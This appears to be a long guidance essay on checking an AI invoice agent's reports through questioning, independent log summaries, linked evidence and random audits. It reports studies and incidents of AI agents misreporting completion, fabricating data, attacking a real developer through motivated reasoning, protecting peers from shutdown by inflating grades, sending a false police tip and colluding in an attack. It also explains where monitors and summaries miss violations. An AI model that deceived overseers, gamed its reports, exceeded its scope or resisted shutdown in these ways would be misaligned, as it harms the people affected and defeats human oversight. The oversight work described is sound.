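Repeating a question is unlikely to correct a false answer. Wang and colleagues took cases in which six models had wrongly reported a task as complete and asked the models again what stage it had reached. All 820 answers repeated the mistake. Even after the researchers removed the original wrong label from the conversation, no model answered correctly more than 0.6% of the time. So a direct question may bring out something the agent omitted, but the director needs the record to correct a false statement.

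### Training models to confess

Developers can also try to train models to answer such questions honestly. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, a December 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, describes one method. After a version of GPT-5 gave its main answer, the researchers asked it for a confession, a separate account of whether it had followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. In training, they rewarded the confession only for honesty, and this score didn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a coding task could keep whatever reward the cheating had earned and gain another for admitting it. The method relies on it being easier to earn that second reward by admitting the cheating than by covering it up convincingly.

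The researchers tested the model in situations designed to provoke faults, such as inventing facts or exploiting a weak grader. It often confessed to faults that its main answer had hidden, although training improved this only modestly. On average, it misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of faults it left unconfessed depends on how often it misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, that share would be 22%. A model also can't confess to a fault it doesn't recognise, such as the actions that AISI's models described as allowed.

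An approver who penalizes the agent for confessing can undo the separation that the method depends on. A single renewal decision doesn't retrain the model, but a developer that trained later models on renewal results would reward them for confessing less. The firm can partly preserve the separation by using confessions to choose what to check and basing the decision on what the checks find.

### How far to trust stated reasons

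Other records can rarely confirm an agent's reasons, and a recent incident at AISI shows how badly such reasons can mislead.

In July 2026, during a hacking test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer who was not part of the test. It submitted a malicious change to the developer's project and created fake accounts to press for the change's approval. It called the people it was attacking "personas", meaning simulated characters in the exercise.

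In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much this belief mattered by recreating the moment before the attack with simulated tools. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real outsider. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it about the attack.

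With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run observed, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

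The wording of the question mattered here too. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models. For renewal, an agent's sensible answer about what it would do is weak evidence of how it will behave. If the finance director asks whether the agent would ever grant a forbidden discount, the answer adds little to a check of whether it has already granted one.

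Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of reason they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the developer's project and concluded that the developer was an AI. Human developers use such assistants too, so the file wasn't evidence either way. All 15 kinds supported the view that the developer was simulated, in which case continuing would have been acceptable. If these were ordinary mistakes, some should have supported the view that the developer was real.

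Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also became more likely to call the developer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support this. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, but they didn't have enough information about the model's training to establish the cause. Anthropic describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues say Anthropic's system for reviewing such work afterwards would probably not have flagged the case, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify its actions.

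An approver can look for this pattern without judging each reason on its own. Suppose the invoice agent lists 20 decisions that rested on an assumption it hadn't checked. If all 20 assumptions allowed it to carry on, its reasons deserve less weight than if some had led it to stop or ask for help. This comparison is fair only if the director asks both for cases where the agent carried on and for cases where it stopped or asked for help.

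A report that mentions no doubts also means little, because the agent may never have considered whether its actions could harm people. In the AISI experiments, models considered possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

Even so, the researchers relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and describe it as crucial to understanding the incident. Without the references to "personas", they would have had a record of an attack but little idea why it happened. These experiments covered only hacking tasks, and an agent that collects invoices may reason differently. But the AISI case supports using an agent's reasons as leads to investigate, even when they are a poor justification for what it did.

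### When renewal depends on the answer

An agent that knows its mandate is about to end might write a different report from one whose future is settled. None of the studies described here tested this directly. Wang and colleagues changed who would finish a task, but not whether the agent would stay in service. Lynch and colleagues found covert sabotage again in a simulated agent facing shutdown, but this result can't show that the threat of shutdown caused the concealment unless the same agent is also tested without that threat.

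There is reason to expect some effect. Renewal would let an agent continue its task, so the effect wouldn't require any wish to survive. Mythos 5's invalid reasons also all favoured continuing. But it isn't obvious which way the report would change, because an agent could support its renewal by exaggerating either its results or how much work remains. The effect might also be small compared with the errors that agents make when nothing is at stake.

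Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving many copies of an agent the same log, with a few planted failures, and asking each for a report. They would tell half the copies that their renewal depended on the report, and the other half that the firm had already renewed them. If the true rate of reports omitting a failure were 30% when renewal was at stake and 20% when it wasn't, about 290 reports in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. However, recent models often recognise tests of this kind, which could hide the effect.

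Until someone runs such an experiment, the firm can at least avoid drawing attention to the stakes by asking the same questions in the same words every month, without mentioning renewal. The agent may still learn about the decision from the emails it reads. If its September account is much more favourable than those for July and August, and the ledger shows no similar improvement, the director should look more closely at September.

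### A request for the invoice agent

For the quarterly account, the harness should pause the agent's other work and give it access to the full log. The director could then ask:

1. Which invoices on the 1 July list are still unpaid, how much does each customer owe, and who is now responsible for collecting it?
2. When did you offer or draft a price below the invoice amount? Include offers that you withdrew or that the system blocked.
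3. Which scripts, subagents or accounts did you create, and which settings did you change?
4. Which steps of your July plan did you drop or replace, and when?
5. Which attempts failed, and what did you do next?
6. Which decisions rested on an assumption that you did not check? Include cases in which it led you to stop or ask for help.

The request should tell the agent to give a log entry for every answer and to write "unverified" beside any result that it hasn't confirmed in a record. If it finds no entry, it should report what it searched. The answers to the first four questions might look like this:

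| Question | Answer | Log entry | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 invoices worth £90,000 are unpaid, and the solicitor has three of them | 39,870 (ledger, 30 September) and 31,204 (handover email) | Amounts and handover confirmed; solicitor's progress unverified |
| 2 | I offered one customer 5% off on 9 August | 17,406 (sent email) | Offer confirmed; amount paid unverified |
| 3 | I created no scripts, subagents or accounts and changed no settings | None found in a search of entries 1 to 40,000 | Unverified |
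| 4 | I stopped checking disputed invoices against contracts on 22 July because it took too long | 9,880 (last contract check) | Date confirmed; reason unverified |

The agent's marks are provisional. A checker still has to open each entry, because the entry may not support the answer or may contain only the agent's own earlier words. For the third answer, the checker also has to search outside the log, since a script that the harness failed to record would not appear there.

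The director can also ask a question whose answer is already in the mail gateway's records, such as which customers received two demands on the same day. If the agent leaves out a customer who appears in those records, the director has a reason to check its other answers more thoroughly. Asking a few such questions each quarter would help the firm estimate how often the agent leaves things out.

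## Having someone else summarise the record

A checker can use the agent's answers to choose which entries to open, but the finance director still doesn't know what is in the rest of the log. It has 40,000 entries, too many for almost any approver to read, and most are routine. The approver therefore needs a summary, which someone other than the agent can write.

### Four possible writers

The easiest summary writer to arrange is the same model in a fresh session. The firm's contract with the vendor already covers its customers' data, and the new session can work from the full log instead of the agent's trimmed context and old notes. But it has the same training as the agent and probably the same blind spots. When Wang and colleagues questioned models again, removing the original mistake made almost no difference.

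A model from another vendor is less likely to repeat the agent's errors, but the firm has to send records of its customers' debts and excuses to a second company. A human analyst can phone a customer, may know which debtor is also the firm's largest client, and has a reputation to protect. But reading the record takes more than a week, so in practice the analyst will skim it.

A fixed program can count emails, part-paid invoices and payment plans longer than six months. It gives the same answer every time, and plausible explanations in the log don't affect it. But someone has to decide in advance what it counts, and it can't easily distinguish a polite reminder from a threatening one.

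### What a summary keeps

Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, tested how well a summary can replace the full log, using 900 logs of agents doing office tasks and customer service. A small model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, wrote a chronological account of each log without being told which rules would be checked later. The same model then received one account and one rule, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely it was that the agent had broken the rule. For comparison, it also made these ratings from the full logs and from lists of names, amounts and file paths that a rule-based program had extracted.

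Each score below is the chance that the model rates a log with a violation as more suspicious than one without. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The computer-use column comes from another 159 logs, which the model checked for sabotage.

| What the model read | One forbidden action (customer service) | Several facts combined (office tasks) | Sabotage during computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
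| Written summary | 0.938 | 0.777 | 0.770 |
| Full log | 0.830 | 0.706 | 0.896 |
| Program's list | 0.963 | 0.624 | Not reported |

The program did best on simple rules such as "do not cancel a reservation", partly because for half of those logs it could read tool-call details that were missing from the model's version. It did much worse on rules that combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone whose address the user hadn't mentioned. On customer service rules of this kind, it scored 0.496.

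A model does better with a summary than with the log it came from, and length seems to be part of the reason. Adding the full record of actions back to the summary lowered the office-task score from 0.777 to 0.691. The model did as well with the full log as with the summary when it had to list the relevant actions before deciding. Picking out those actions seems to be the useful step, and summarising does it once for all later questions.

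Checking a summary instead of the full log saves considerable computation. Models process text in word fragments called tokens. Writing a summary of an office-task log took about 32,000 tokens and each check of the summary about 2,100, while each check of the full log took about 30,000. The summary therefore used fewer tokens in total once there were two rules to check. It saves little if a director asks every question at once, because a model can check several rules in one reading of the full log. It is more useful for questions that come up later, such as when a customer complains in November about something the agent did in July.

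A good summary keeps each action together with its details. Nagarajan and colleagues checked 611 actions that had a recipient, an amount or a file. The chronological accounts gave that detail alongside the action in 71% of cases, compared with 30% when the same model filled in a form with fixed headings. One form combined ten purchases into a single line and left out an amount that a spending rule depended on. Similarly, a summary that said only "agreed ten payment plans" would be useless for checking the six-month limit.

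Summaries did badly when the evidence was in long file contents or the wording of messages. On two rules about what an email revealed or whether the user had asked for an action, the summary scored 0.127 lower than the full log. Summaries also tended to leave out who had acted. In one set of tasks, the customer could change settings too, and the model often blamed the agent for what the customer had done. An invoice agent that shares the accounts system with staff could likewise be blamed for what staff did.

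Even where summaries did well, the model reading them missed many violations. With false alarms held to about one in ten, it caught 60% of violations of the combined rules when it read the summary and 6% when it read the full log. A larger model reading the full log caught 45%. The researchers didn't test agents that try to hide evidence from the summariser. They advise firms to keep the original logs and have a person read them before any serious decision.

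### Narration and unfinished work

A summariser can mistake the agent's description of an action for the action itself, as the reader models in *Hearsay* and the lenient judge in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study often did. To guard against this, the summariser can write a first version from the tool calls and their results alone, then add the agent's explanations and label them as the agent's.

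Tool results can also mislead if the summary leaves out how the command ended. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents a case from July 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. When a session grows too long, Claude Code compacts it, replacing the earlier conversation with a summary and continuing from there. A user had it run a script that sent queries to an outside service and was supposed to save the replies in a file. Replies to the first two queries appeared on screen, but the script then hit a time limit and the system stopped it before it saved them.

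The summary listed both queries as completed, with specific results, although the output file contained no successful queries. It also didn't mention that the script had ended abnormally. A later session, running a different Claude model, took these results as fact, and so did the user.

The paper doesn't explain why the file listed 11 attempts, all failed, when two replies had succeeded and the script had stopped before saving. The account is based on one user's experience of one tool. The paper calls the failure reproducible and gives steps for reproducing it, but reports no repeated trials. It does describe three similar mistakes from the same two days, including a database update that had silently failed for 20 days while the model reported that the system was working.

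Although this is a single case, it suggests a simple fix. A harness can store each command's output with its exit code, the number that shows whether the command finished normally. The summariser can then mark results from a failed command as unconfirmed until someone has checked the file. If a mail script stops after two of forty reminders, the summary should report two attempts with an unknown outcome.

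An independent summariser will inherit this kind of error if it works from the compacted history, so the firm should give it the original entries. This is another reason to keep a log that the harness can't shorten.

### Leniency towards other models

If the summariser and the agent are the same model, the summariser may favour work that resembles its own. Researchers have mostly studied this bias in models that grade answers. A model's preference for its own answers is weak evidence of bias because those answers may be better, a problem that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. A fairer test is to compare the model's rating of its own answer with other models' ratings of the same answer.

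By that method, every model tested in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) favoured its own answers to medical questions. The models favoured answers from their own family about as much. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so taking the agent's name off the log is unlikely to help much.

Other results are weaker or point the other way. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges chose their own family's output 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points more often than other judges did, but a Qwen judge chose its family's output 2.8 points less often. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own families, and neither did *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which used human ratings to allow for differences in quality.

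None of these studies involved summaries of an agent's log, which leave less room for taste than judgments of medical advice or stories. The studies give the firm a reason to prefer another vendor's model if the cost and privacy risks are similar, but not to pay a lot for one.

The stakes of a renewal may matter more than whether the summariser and the agent come from the same model family. According to *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models in its tests, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect themselves or another model, sometimes by deliberately putting errors in their answers. In one scenario, which closely resembles a renewal, a model has to write a report on another model's financial results and grade them from A to C, and a C leads to shutdown. The correct grade is a C, so the model can protect its peer only by inflating the grade.

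*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* gave four models decisions about shutdown. Some overrode the process, some refused on principle and some complied fully. When a peer was part of the situation, GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 43% of cases, up from 1% without a peer, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 83%, up from 2%. These figures concern the model's own survival, so they don't show how generously it would describe another agent. *Peer Preservation in LLMs: A Replication and Deep Dive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused the task because they considered shutting down a peer unethical. A refusal would be inconvenient, but the director would at least notice it.

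The researchers built these situations to provoke the behaviour, and newer models may act differently, but the precautions take almost no effort. The firm can ask for a factual account of the log without mentioning renewal or asking for a grade or recommendation. Nagarajan and colleagues similarly told their summariser to record facts and leave out any verdict. Leaving out the grade removes the chance to inflate it, but the summariser can still omit a breach.

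### Claims from subagents

A three-month log may be too long for one model to read at once. If the summariser gives each week to a different subagent, it writes the final account from about a dozen short reports. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on such reports without checking them, so a confident sentence about week seven could be based only on one subagent's report.

If the agent being summarised used subagents, its harness may have filed their reports as tool results, which makes them look like evidence from outside the model. The summariser should treat these reports as statements by an AI system and look for the emails or payments they describe. Subagents that help write the summary should return entry numbers with every claim, so that a person can open the entries without repeating the search.

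### What a review of the log can catch

In May 2026, the journal *Science* reported that two AI research agents had made up data and presented only their best results, according to an extract published by Library Learning Space (2026). The underlying study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan machine-learning experiments, run them and write the paper.

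The researchers invented a classification task that the agents couldn't have seen in training. In one experiment they secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so an agent working honestly could hardly score above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In those three runs and two others, it had often used a small part of the data or generated its own, and the final paper didn't always disclose this.

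The press summary is a little harsher than the study. Luo and colleagues found undisclosed substitute data, which made the results misleading, but they did not find proof of an intention to deceive. In one Agent Laboratory run, the reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping, but the run's paper left this out. The substitution would matter to an approver whether or not it was meant to deceive.

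The evidence of selective reporting is stronger. Each agent chose the best of five experiments, and the researchers swapped the test scores so that the experiment that did worst in training appeared to do best in the final test. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing an experiment by its final test score inflates the result, because the test is then no longer an independent check.

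Luo and colleagues then asked a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find such faults. For each of four faults, they collected 200 projects, half of which had that fault. The model received either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Caught from the paper alone | False alarms | Caught with logs and code | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of test data | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
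| Training on the test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of a performance measure | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The model did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. This is the clearest evidence that a summariser needs the log as well as the agent's report. In *BadScientist*, a related test by Jiang, Feng and colleagues, AI reviewers accepted up to 18% of fabricated papers.

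When the model has the logs and code, it catches 78% of faults, but false alarms limit the value of its warnings. If one project in ten has a given fault, a warning is right about 22% of the time. A clean result is more useful, because it cuts the chance of a fault from 10% to about 3%. A warning based on the paper alone leaves the chance at about 10%.

Real logs may be harder. The researchers planted some of the faults by hand and told the model which fault to look for and how to recognise it. A summariser asked only to describe three months of work has no such help. However, the model dates from 2025, and a current one might do better. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that the findings deserve to be taken seriously and that such tools already carry warnings about the need for human oversight, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled"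 Researchers*. But a firm that lets an agent work alone for three months gives up oversight at every stage.

### Linking each sentence to the record

A summary is much easier to check if each sentence leads to the entries behind it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a tool that builds these links while a coding agent works, without relying on the agent to report what it is doing. It works in stages:

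1. The tool copies the session transcript unchanged. Fixed rules then split it into messages, tool calls and results, and flag any lines they don't recognise.
2. A model groups related records into units, such as a command and its output, and identifies the files, tables and plots that the agent used or produced.
3. The model groups these units into phases, such as inspecting data, doing the work, validating it and stating a conclusion.
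4. The model adds labelled links, for example that a script "produces" a table, that a test "checked" a change, or that a table "supports" a claim.

The reviewer starts from a claim, follows the links backwards and opens the original records. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this on two sessions of OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. In one, the agent analysed air-quality data, and the links led from its conclusion back through a plot and tables to a script that had failed, been repaired and been run again. In the other, the agent added a function to a software library. It reported one passing test run in its final message, but the links showed two runs that had tested different things. The second took place after the agent had fixed a case it had missed.

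These demonstrations show that the tool can produce useful links, but not how often it does. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how many links were wrong or test whether reviewers found more errors with the tool. They acknowledge that the model's grouping and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and advise treating them as an aid to review.

*FabScore*, by Zhao, Ng and colleagues (2026), checks claims as well as locating the evidence for them. It treats each number and figure label in an AI-written paper as a separate claim, and a coding agent reads and runs the code to check each one. *FabScore* reports 98.6% precision in detecting fabrications, based on human evaluation. This means that nearly everything it flagged was fabricated, but precision doesn't measure how many fabrications it missed. For the invoice agent, rerunning the work would mean recalculating the total from the bank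 statement, but nobody can rerun a phone call with a customer.

Links can also go out of date. *Assay* (2026), a tool for AI-written software, tracks which claims changes to the code have made stale, and it corrects a claim by adding a new entry that refers to the old one. A renewal summary similarly needs dates, because "£90,000 is unpaid" may be true on 30 September and false when the director reads it a week later.

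### A worked example

Suppose the invoice agent's log for one morning in September has ten entries. The numbers 311, 312 and 313 refer to invoices.

| Entry | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accounts tool | Overdue: 311 (£4,000), 312 (£2,500), 313 (£1,800) |
| 2 | File tool | Opened the contract for 311 |
| 3 | Agent's text | "I have checked all three invoices against their contracts" |
| 4 | Mail tool | Reminder for 311 delivered |
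| 5 | Mail tool | Reminder for 312 timed out; no delivery confirmation |
| 6 | Subagent's report | "The customer for 313 has agreed to pay in full" |
| 7 | Mail tool | Email from the customer for 313: "We dispute this amount" |
| 8 | Mail tool | Email to the customer for 311 offering 5% off for payment this week |
| 9 | Mail tool | Email from the customer for 311 accepting the offer |
| 10 | Accounts tool | Payments received by noon: none |

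A faithful summary might read:

> Three invoices worth £8,300 were overdue (entry 1). The agent wrote that it had checked all three against their contracts (3), but the log shows it opening only one (2). It sent a reminder for invoice 311 (4). The reminder for 312 timed out and may not have arrived (5). A subagent reported that the customer for 313 would pay in full (6), but the customer disputed the amount in an email (7). The agent offered the customer for 311 a 5% discount, which the mandate forbids (8), and the customer accepted (9). No payment had arrived by noon (10).

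A bad summary of the same morning is shorter and more pleasant to read:

> The agent checked all three overdue invoices against their contracts and sent reminders for 311 and 312. The customer for 313 has agreed to pay in full. The agent also used some commercial flexibility to secure a promise of payment this week from the customer for 311.

| Error in the bad summary | Cause | Entries that expose it |
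|---|---|---|
| All three contracts checked | Took the agent's narration for an action | 2 and 3 |
| Reminder sent for 312 | Turned an unfinished result into a confirmed one | 5 |
| Customer for 313 agreed to pay | Passed on a subagent's claim unchecked | 6 and 7 |
| "Commercial flexibility" | Described a breach of the mandate leniently | 8 |

Adding entry numbers to the bad summary would not fix it. The first sentence could cite entry 3, which contains matching words, and the claim about 313 could cite entry 6. A checker should reject both citations, because those entries contain only a model's own words. The phrase about flexibility is harder to catch, because the customer did promise to pay. Only someone who knows that the mandate forbids discounts and reads entry 8 will see what is wrong with it.

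A counting program would find one contract opened for three invoices and one reminder delivered out of two, which exposes the first two errors. It would probably miss the customer's dispute unless someone had given it the words to search for. A model from any vendor could notice the dispute if it read the email, and a person could then open entries 6 to 8 in under a minute. For the invoice agent, it would be sensible to run the program first, then give its counts and the original log to a model. The model would write the account, citing entry numbers, and an analyst would open the entries cited for any sentence that could change the decision.

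## Auditing a sample of the agent's actions

If an analyst opens only the entries cited in a summary, they check only what the summary's writer chose to mention. If the summary leaves out a forbidden discount, the analyst won't open the email that offered it. An audit starts from the actions themselves, so the auditor can choose what to check without relying on the agent's report or anyone's summary of it.

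### The procedure

1. List every action in the second record for the period.
2. Check every action that could do serious harm.
3. Draw a random sample from the rest.
4. Compare each checked action with the mandate and with its real effect.

The list of actions has to come from the second record, because a list taken from the agent's log would omit any action missing from the log. For the invoice agent, the second record means the mail gateway and the accounts system. If the log contains actions that the second record doesn't, the auditor should investigate those separately.

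The approver should define the high-consequence actions before the mandate begins, using facts that a program can read from the second record. For the invoice agent, these might be every payment plan, every change to an amount owed, every email that mentions a price or legal action, and every new login or script. The definition should not rely on the agent's labels, because an agent that treats a discount as routine will label it routine.

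Someone outside the team that runs the agent should draw the sample at random after the period has ended. If the team knows the sample in advance, it can tidy up those cases. If the auditor instead picks actions that look interesting, they can infer little about the others from the results.

Each check uses records outside the log. For a payment plan, the auditor reads the email offering it, compares the plan's length with the six-month limit, and looks at the bank statement to see what the customer paid. It helps to open the customer's whole file because some breaches involve more than one action, as when consecutive plans together exceed the limit.

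If a record is missing, the auditor should mark the action as undecidable and keep it in the sample. Replacing it with an action that is easier to check would hide the gap in the records.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose a share p of the actions on the list break the mandate. A single random draw misses them with probability 1 − p, and n draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

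1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a 95% chance, n has to be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p.

| Share of actions that break the mandate | Violations among 12,000 actions | Actions to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 59 |
| 1% | 120 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 12 | 2,995 |

The length of the list hardly matters when the sample is a small part of it, so 299 checks work about as well for 12 million actions as for 12,000. When the sample is a large part of the list, the formula gives slightly more checks than needed, because it allows for the same action to be drawn twice. In the last row, checking about 2,650 different actions would be enough.

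A small random sample is usually enough to find violations that happen often. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 test runs. An auditor who read 11 of those 43 runs, chosen at random, would have had a 95% chance of reading at least one of those nine.

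A random sample is likely to miss a rare violation, however serious, because every action has the same chance of selection. If the invoice agent did one terrible thing in 12,000 actions, such as sending every customer's debts to a stranger, a random sample of 300 would have a 2.5% chance (300/12,000) of including it. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the auditor would need to check 11,400 actions. The procedure therefore takes out the high-consequence actions first and checks them all, then samples the rest to estimate how common ordinary violations are.

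Reading one whole week of the log is easier than opening 300 scattered actions, and the auditor can better see how the actions connect. But violations often come in bursts, which an audit of a single week can miss. Suppose a faulty script caused 120 violations in one week of a twelve-week mandate. An auditor who read one random week, about 1,000 actions, would have a one in twelve chance of finding the problem. A random sample of 300 actions from the whole period would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the violations.

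All these figures are correct only if the auditor recognises every violation in the sample. Human and model auditors both miss some. If an auditor recognises only 60% of violations, and 1% of the agent's actions are violations, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes 498 checks instead of 299.

### A worked renewal

Suppose that 12,000 of the invoice agent's 40,000 logged steps reached the firm's business systems and so appear in the second record. They include 640 emails, 1,360 changes to the accounts and 10,000 look-ups of customer files. The finance director's rules pick out 400 as high-consequence, which leaves 11,600 for the random draw. With plausible times for each check, the work looks like this:

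| Part of the audit | Actions | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-consequence actions | 400 | 10 | 67 |
| Random sample of the rest | 300 | 4 | 20 |
| Building the list and following up problems | | | 13 |
| Total | 700 | | 100 |

The audit takes 100 hours and, at £40 an hour, costs £4,000, about 1% of the £410,000 the agent collected. Checking all 12,000 actions at four minutes each would take 800 hours. Whether the audit is worthwhile depends on what the firm would let the agent do next quarter. A firm that plans to let it agree larger payment plans has more reason to pay for the audit than one that would renew the same narrow permissions.

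In this example, the auditor finds two breaches among the 400 high-consequence actions: the 5% discount that the agent admitted, and a customer whose two consecutive plans came to nine months, which it didn't mention. The random sample of 300 is clean. The auditor could then write:

We checked all 400 actions that met the firm's definition of high consequence and found two breaches. We also checked 300 of the other 11,600 actions, drawn at random, and found none. If more than 1% of those 11,600 had broken the mandate, we would have had less than a 5% chance of finding none in the sample. We cannot rule out fewer breaches than that, and we did not audit actions missing from the second record.

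One per cent of 11,600 is 116 actions, so the agent could have committed a fair number of violations even if the sample is clean. The director can't conclude from a clean sample that the agent stayed within its mandate, and the two breaches contradict that claim anyway. Strictly, a clean sample doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the violation rate is below 1% either, because that probability also depends on what the director thought likely before the audit.

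If the auditor found one violation in the sample, the best estimate would be about 39 violations among the 11,600 actions, and the 95% upper limit would rise to about 180. If the agent's team dealt only with that one case, an estimated 38 others would remain in the accounts. If the auditor found no violations but couldn't decide six of the 300 cases because records were missing, and all six were in fact violations, the upper limit on the violation rate would be nearly 4%.

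A clean sample of 3,000 would lower the limit to 0.1%, but the checks would take 200 hours instead of 20. The director would probably do better to widen the definition of high consequence or to build up evidence over time. Four clean quarterly samples of 300 would together give a limit of about 0.25%, as long as the model, its tools and the mandate stayed the same all year.

The firm can also spread the audit out by checking 25 random actions a week, which still totals 300. If 1% of actions are violations, the auditor then has a 78% chance of finding one by the end of week six, whereas an audit at renewal can't find any before week thirteen.

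### What unread logs cost

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website that collects information for the Philadelphia police. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model was taking part in an automated test in which it made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. Anthropic so far interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

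Anthropic published its account on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Police said that Anthropic notified them on 7 October and that the company told them it had discovered the tip on 28 September, according to a statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The White House also dated the discovery of this group of incidents to late September, in a statement quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* dates the notification to 8 October, perhaps because company and police representatives met that day.

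So Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip, and the police learned of it after 81, although they'd had their own record of it all along. KSAT's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that when the police looked, they found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The spam filter had kept it from investigators, which is the main reason it did so little damage. Either organization's record would have revealed the tip in July if anyone had checked it.

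Anthropic describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal, and the police account supports this for this tip. But Anthropic stopped the automated test only after the discovery, so for ten weeks nothing prevented a similar submission. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since decided to cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards and monitoring work, which also interrupts tests that were causing no trouble.

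The tip also shows why an auditor has to look at an action's real effects. The model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive. But The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions". An auditor who compared the action only with the instructions might have passed it, while one who checked where the form had gone would have seen the problem at once. A small random sample would probably have missed the tip, but a rule to check every form sent to an outside organisation would have caught it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* cites the US State Department as saying that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the department's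 website, and the same rule would have covered those.

Auditing a larger sample doesn't reveal actions missing from the list it is drawn from. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of individual agent runs, from cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. It found three cases of models breaking into real systems. In August, while preparing material for an outside investigator, it came across a set of transcripts the search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. These contained a fourth break-in, from January.

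Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Anthropic published that result less than three weeks before it discovered the Philadelphia tip. The tip doesn't contradict the result, because Anthropic considers it much less serious than the four incidents, but a search for the worst incidents evidently doesn't reveal all the lesser ones.

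### An audit after the event

The best-documented outside audit of agents so far followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test in which agents were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined the attack. OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its findings and methods.

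Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. At eight hours a day, their combined time came to less than seven minutes per transcript. They therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript.

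METR's access improved during the work. OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 (partly overlapping) transcripts that matched a simple search for use of the agents' main message board. The larger set led METR to revise its report substantially. For example, until the third visit METR had thought that a recurring term in the messages referred to a phase of a project. It was actually the name of an agent, usually one that coordinated much of the work.

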